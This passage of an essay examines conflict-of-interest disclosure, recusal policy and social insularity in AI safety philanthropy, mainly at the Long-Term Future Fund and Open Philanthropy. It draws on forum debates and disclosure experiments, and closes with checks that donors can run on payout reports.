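In the comments on *Request for Feedback*, Larks said the lack of public disclosure made Open Philanthropy's work significantly harder to trust. Open Philanthropy had said its growing secrecy was partly because its reasoning was too complex to share and might help hostile actors, but Larks saw little connection between these reasons and hiding conflicts of interest. Larks, who had also drawn the comparison between private and public companies, thought a fund raising money from the public owed its donors more. Habryka largely agreed, and said he wanted to copy Open Philanthropy's reluctance to use recusal but not its reluctance to disclose.

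Larks's argument seems right for the LTFF. Privacy is a good reason to leave out some details, but "the investigator has a close personal tie to the grantee" reveals very little, and a donor who read it would still know to be careful.

### Later rules at EA Funds

In a 2020 survey, some donors also asked how the Long-Term Future Fund dealt with conflicts of interest, according to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020). EA Funds was developing a policy and intended to have stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

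The same report introduced two new managers and included a recusal note for each. One was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and the other was a contractor for AI Impacts. Each stayed out of the discussion and the vote on a $75,000 grant to their own organization. Habryka wrote up the grant to the Center, and the graduate student wrote up the grant to AI Impacts.

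These two cases show that the fund could use strong recusal and still make a grant. But they were easy cases, because both organizations were well known and the committee had just gained members with a background in AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism's draft general policy, which Habryka quoted in the comments, already required managers to recuse themselves from decisions about their own employers. The notes therefore don't show how the fund would have handled an application from a manager's close friend with an obscure research plan.

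EA Funds later wrote an internal policy that did cover such friends, and Vollmer posted a beta version of it online. By default, a manager with a potentially serious conflict would take no part in the discussion or the vote, and would give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. The manager could still offer information, as an outside referee would. If nobody else at the fund could judge the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by a conflicted manager to none, but the fund's chair and the head of EA Funds had to discuss the case first.

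The policy gave an example of each situation. In the first, a manager is a close friend of someone who has applied for a community-building grant. The manager withdraws, reads the version of the application that the fund sends to referees, and shares their thoughts with the colleague in charge. In the second, a manager lives with an applicant in technical AI safety and is the only available person who knows the research area. Other grantmakers are too busy or have poor judgment. EA Funds would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve its trustees, and might then make the grant anyway.

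This is a sensible compromise between Vollmer's position and Habryka's, because it makes recusal the norm but keeps an exception for the cases Habryka worried about. It was worse for donors in one respect, however. Managers no longer had to disclose conflicts or recusals in payout reports, so donors might not learn when the fund had made an exception. Managers didn't even have to tell the chair what kind of relationship a conflict involved.

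Vollmer's successor confirmed that the beta version was still the most recent policy and hoped to publish a polished one, but didn't know when there would be time. The successor said that in practice, managers with a conflict were often advised to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote. One manager started out recusing themselves over even small conflicts but had since relaxed. They would now always withdraw over a romantic relationship, very likely over a shared home or employer, and probably over a close friendship, but by default would only disclose weaker ties.

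## Judging whether disclosure is enough in a small funding community

A fund could fully follow EA Funds' beta policy and still give most of its money to one group of friends. Suppose a manager withdraws from a friend's application and a colleague takes over. The colleague asks two trusted researchers about the application, and both know the applicant from the same workshops in Berkeley. Nobody still involved in the decision has a tie close enough to declare, but a stranger with an equally good plan might have had no references.

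Critics of AI safety funding often treat two complaints as one. The first is that a personal tie biased a particular grant, and the second is that applicants, referees and funders all come from one social circle. Disclosure helps with the first because donors learn which grant to look at more carefully, but it does little about the second, which is largely about people who never applied, or who applied without knowing anyone the committee trusted.

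### The little-known grantees of 2019

After the LTFF published its August 2019 grants, a commenter noticed that most recipients of grants for independent AI safety research in that round and the previous one had almost no online presence. The commenter would have expected to see among them some of the people who wrote interesting posts about AI safety on LessWrong, an online forum, and named five of these writers.

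Habryka replied that he was excited about such people too, but that few of them had applied. Some grantees had come through Alex Zhu's networking, which Habryka said tended to select for slightly different things. Given who had applied, he thought the results were still pretty good.

One of the five said they had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had turned them down. They were about to apply seriously but still had no references, because they knew few people in the research community. They suspected that people who post online are slightly more isolated than average, since anyone with colleagues in the field can get feedback in conversation, but they doubted the effect was large.

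Another commenter said that most researchers in the field rarely posted on LessWrong, and that the people one met at private research retreats were on average better than those one met online. The first commenter answered that it was hard for outsiders to get into those circles, because some workshops were invitation-only and others cost too much to be worth the trip.

A conflict-of-interest note would reveal none of this. A manager who meets a promising researcher at a retreat and encourages them to apply may have no tie worth declaring, and a payout report doesn't list the equally promising researcher who wasn't invited. Habryka's explanation is plausible, but outsiders would also submit few applications if they thought they had little chance.

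### Critics of insularity and the replies to them

Larks had worried about the concentration of funding since at least 2017. Nick Beckstead was then managing the LTFF and working at Open Philanthropy, which Larks thought probably made him the most important funder of AI safety work. Larks admired Beckstead and thought he probably knew more about the subject than Larks did, but didn't want the health of the field to depend on one person. Both of Beckstead's jobs were public, so more disclosure would not have addressed this worry.

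In the 2020 review, Larks wrote that many in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to believe the most important thing in choosing whom to fund was to find someone very clever who "gets it". Larks saw a lot of merit in this but feared that it led them to over-fund good talkers and people they knew socially. Larks also thought many funders were biased toward Bay Area projects, so Larks mildly preferred to fund projects elsewhere.

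About ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement made a much broader attack in *Doing EA Better* (2023). They had finished most of it before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors. They argued that a very small number of people controlled most of the funding, and that many of the most powerful were current or former close friends, flatmates or partners. People also moved between funders and grantees. For example, six Open Philanthropy employees, about a tenth of its staff, had worked at FHI. They said they weren't accusing anyone of malpractice.

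The group, ConcernedEAs, also thought that this closeness discouraged criticism. If the main funders all know each other, an applicant who offends one may fear losing the others' support. The group said it would probably stay anonymous until there were costly signals that public criticism wouldn't damage a person's career or funding. The claim that closeness discourages criticism is hard to test because outsiders can't easily tell people who are afraid to criticize funders from people who have no complaints.

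The authors wrote that the LTFF appeared to have stopped publicly reporting conflicts of interest after August 2019, with one exception. That was slightly unfair, since the September 2020 report included two recusal notes, but they were right that reporting had declined. They wanted stricter rules and more public reporting, but most of their remedies addressed the wider social circle. They suggested a funding lottery, in which a funder removes the clearly bad proposals and picks at random from the rest. A lottery would stop friendship from influencing the final choice, although somebody would still have to decide which proposals were clearly bad.

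Some of these ideas came from Carla Zoe Cremer, who had co-written a paper criticizing the methods of existential risk research. She said that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. In *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft she circulated among funders, she asked for detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. She also asked each institution in the movement to halve its reliance on the movement's own funders within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good. She proposed making funding decisions collective over the same period, starting with small experimental pots of money.

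One of Cremer's proposals, much cheaper than the others, was to have a random sample of people from the movement evaluate the decisions of an existing funding committee. This could reveal whether the committee favored its friends, without taking away its power to decide. It would be less useful for detecting a bias that the whole movement shared, unless the sample included outsiders.

Cremer later said that the leaders she had approached showed no interest in following up. A commenter who disagreed with her overall approach still considered some of her measures basic requirements for any well-run organization, including better disclosure of conflicts, clearer information about funding and protection for whistleblowers.

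Holden Karnofsky replied to *Doing EA Better* that in such a small movement, it was unsurprising that the same people turned up at several leading organizations. Funders often hire from their grantees, and their former staff often go to work for grantees. He agreed that organizations should disclose conflicts and handle them properly, and said some conflicts concerned him. He did not think Open Philanthropy was likely to reject applicants for their opinions, and he hadn't seen a promising alternative to concentrated funding. He also couldn't see how to define the movement's "members" for a vote without giving someone a lot of discretion over who counted.

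A former grantmaker at another of the EA Funds wrote more bluntly that giving half of Open Philanthropy's money to a randomly chosen Frenchman would probably make the movement less of an echo chamber but would still be a terrible idea. Another commenter pointed out that most large charitable funders don't let the public make their major decisions, and that under a voting system, whoever controlled the voter register would control the money.

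These objections are good reasons not to hand over the money, but weaker reasons to reject outside scrutiny. It may be normal for funders to hire from grantees, but donors can't learn from that how well a funder judges people it has never worked with. *Doing EA Better* made the more modest point that there was no good public information on how well grantmakers predict the success of the projects they fund, and that point deserved a better answer.

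A critic in the forum discussion *Criticism thread: What things should OpenPhil improve on* suggested that AI safety might be especially prone to insularity because the technical problem is so hard that grantmakers end up trusting only people very close to them. The critic blamed community norms and the concentration of power rather than any individual. It seems plausible that the difficulty has this effect, because when nobody can yet tell which research will work, grantmakers have to rely more on their opinion of the researcher, and it is easier to form a high opinion of someone they talk to every week.

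### The case for funding people one knows

A grantmaker who has worked with an applicant may know whether they finish projects, admit mistakes and change their minds when the evidence changes. A new project has no published results to compare with this knowledge. Despite worries about social bias, Larks argued in several reviews that the newer an organization is, the more of its funding should come from people who know it well. As it builds a record that strangers can check, it can raise money from a wider group of less expert donors, as a startup does when it goes public.

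Larks added in 2020 that even funders with close personal knowledge should give more weight to past results, to help overcome their biases. Personal knowledge would then still matter a lot for first grants, but less for renewals. So a renewal that rests mainly on a manager's high opinion of the grantee is more worrying than a first grant that does.

A reviewer's personal knowledge of an applicant can be useful but too risky to act on. A forum commenter argued against funding a project to reduce a man-made existential risk if it would be rejected without the vote of the applicant's close friend. It is often very hard to tell whether such a project will do good or harm, which leaves a lot of room for self-deception. EA Funds, by contrast, said in its beta policy that it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation. The commenter's rule seems better for projects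 that could do serious harm, and EA Funds' rule seems better for grants like a student's living costs.

Funders can also cite open applications and published reasons. The LTFF's chair from 2021 replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time, and believed this brought in good grants that other funders would have missed. But as applications increased, she stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let some grants go unpublished. She said the fund went from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine." In 2023 she wrote that publishing less had favored making more good grants over contributing to public understanding, and that she still thought this was a good trade.

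The trade may have been good for applicants, but it made the charge of insularity harder to answer. An open form lets people without connections to the fund apply, but donors can't tell how those applicants fare unless the fund publishes its results and reasons. One former manager left because she was short of time, and didn't return because she had grown skeptical of funding that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". She thought the fund had recruited managers from too narrow a pool, and that more people could do the job well if they had more time and support.

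### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure can also have a perverse effect on the person who discloses. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as estimators guessed the value of coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, got a better look and sent the estimators written advice. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of their estimators knew about that incentive.

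| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $4 higher when the estimators knew about the conflict, perhaps because they expected the estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt a warning made exaggeration fair. The estimators discounted the advice too little. The disclosed advice was $7.68 higher than the advice in the group whose advisers wanted accuracy, but the estimators subtracted only an extra $3.75, about half of what they needed to.

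LTFF managers wrote under their own names for donors who might read the next report too, while the advisers in the experiment gave anonymous advice to strangers and couldn't refuse the payment that biased them. So the experiment is better evidence that readers discount conflicted advice too little than that a fund manager would exaggerate a friend's merits after disclosing the friendship.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose their conflicts, or could choose to, were more likely to turn them down, apparently because they wanted to have nothing to declare. Habryka's 2020 draft would have given managers with several kinds of tie a similar choice between stepping aside and letting the fund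 publish the tie. When EA Funds stopped requiring publication, it removed that incentive to step aside.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it. The pressure was weaker if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or if people could decide in private. Donors reading a payout report at home already decide in private, so the pressure is probably a bigger problem inside a committee. After a colleague discloses that an applicant is a close friend, voting against the grant can feel like an accusation. It would help if the chair announced the tie and the managers voted anonymously.

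### Who funds AI safety in 2026

Funding was already concentrated when Larks wrote the 2020 review. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $19 million on AI that year. The LTFF had put roughly two thirds of its much smaller total into AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, had given about $1.2 million to AI work in the one round it had published.

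In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent about ten times as much on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as the LTFF granted for all purposes in its entire history. Its conflict rules therefore affect far more money than the LTFF's did.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many of its staff are involved in, or have close personal ties to, the organizations and communities that benefit from its grants. It publishes a summary of its rules, but donors would also need to know how often it applies them. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it reserved the right to publish individual ties when that would help others learn from its work or improve their own giving. Now that it advises many other donors, that reason applies to many more of its grants.

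In its 2025 policy, Open Philanthropy also banned all staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on important information that wasn't public. The public summary doesn't name the companies. A grantmaker could follow the trading ban and still own shares in a company that a grant might affect.

Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic. He has publicly disclosed that she owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, but said he didn't plan to give the exact amount. He has also said that she has pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge isn't legally binding. This is enough for readers to see that the conflict is serious, and the exact amount would probably change few people's minds.

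He initially left her equity out of one of his posts because he expected readers to assume it, and added it later. Many of his regular readers probably did assume it, but a newcomer might not have known, and in a small community it is easy to forget that newcomers are reading.

More money from the AI industry could reduce the field's dependence on one funder, but it may create new financial conflicts. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) called for a more open conversation about who decides how to spend money from people who work in the industry, and on what basis. Donors who own shares in an AI company have a conflict if they fund research that might criticize it. They can reduce the conflict by letting someone without shares choose the grants.

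Having more funders also helps less if they share advisers. Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that EA Funds would distance itself from Open Philanthropy, which made the LTFF's judgment somewhat more independent. But in a reply to *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, Giving What We Can said that EA Funds was one of the five evaluators it had relied on that giving season. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were then part of the same charity, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can disclosed this conflict and admitted that its close connections were regularly in tension with avoiding conflicts of interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of many evaluators, which should reduce the effect of any one friendship but would do little about a preference most of them share.

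### Checks a donor can run on a payout report

A donor can start with the share of grants that have a declared tie, counted both by number and by money. In August 2019 the share was 23% by number but about 13% by money. There is no correct share, and a fund shouldn't lose donations for declaring its ties honestly. In a field this small, a long report with no declared ties is more suspicious than one with several. If the fund doesn't require managers to declare ties, donors can't learn anything from a report that lists none.

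The value of the second assessment also depends on who gave it. A named person with a different employer and different friends is best. A fellow manager's opinion, like Habryka's on Zhu's housemate, is worth less but still helps if the fellow manager doesn't just endorse the first manager's view. If the reviewer is anonymous, the fund should at least confirm that they have no close tie to the applicant or the manager.

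The report should also explain how the fund found its grantees. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) justified one grant partly on the grounds that "multiple people we trust" had recommended the applicant. That may have been good evidence, but a donor can't tell whether those people knew the applicant's work or only knew the applicant personally. It would be more useful to report how many grantees applied through the open form without knowing any of the managers, and how many a manager had encouraged to apply.

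It is hardest to find out whether the fund ever refused an application from someone with a tie to a manager. Funds rarely publish refusals, for good reasons, but they could publish totals without naming anyone. From March 2022 to March 2023 the LTFF funded 30% of its applications. Suppose 40 applicants had declared ties and the fund had accepted 24 of them, or 60%. That difference would be a good reason to ask an outsider to read a sample of those 24 applications alongside some that the fund had turned down. It wouldn't prove bias, because managers may know unusually good people and may discourage their weaker friends from applying.
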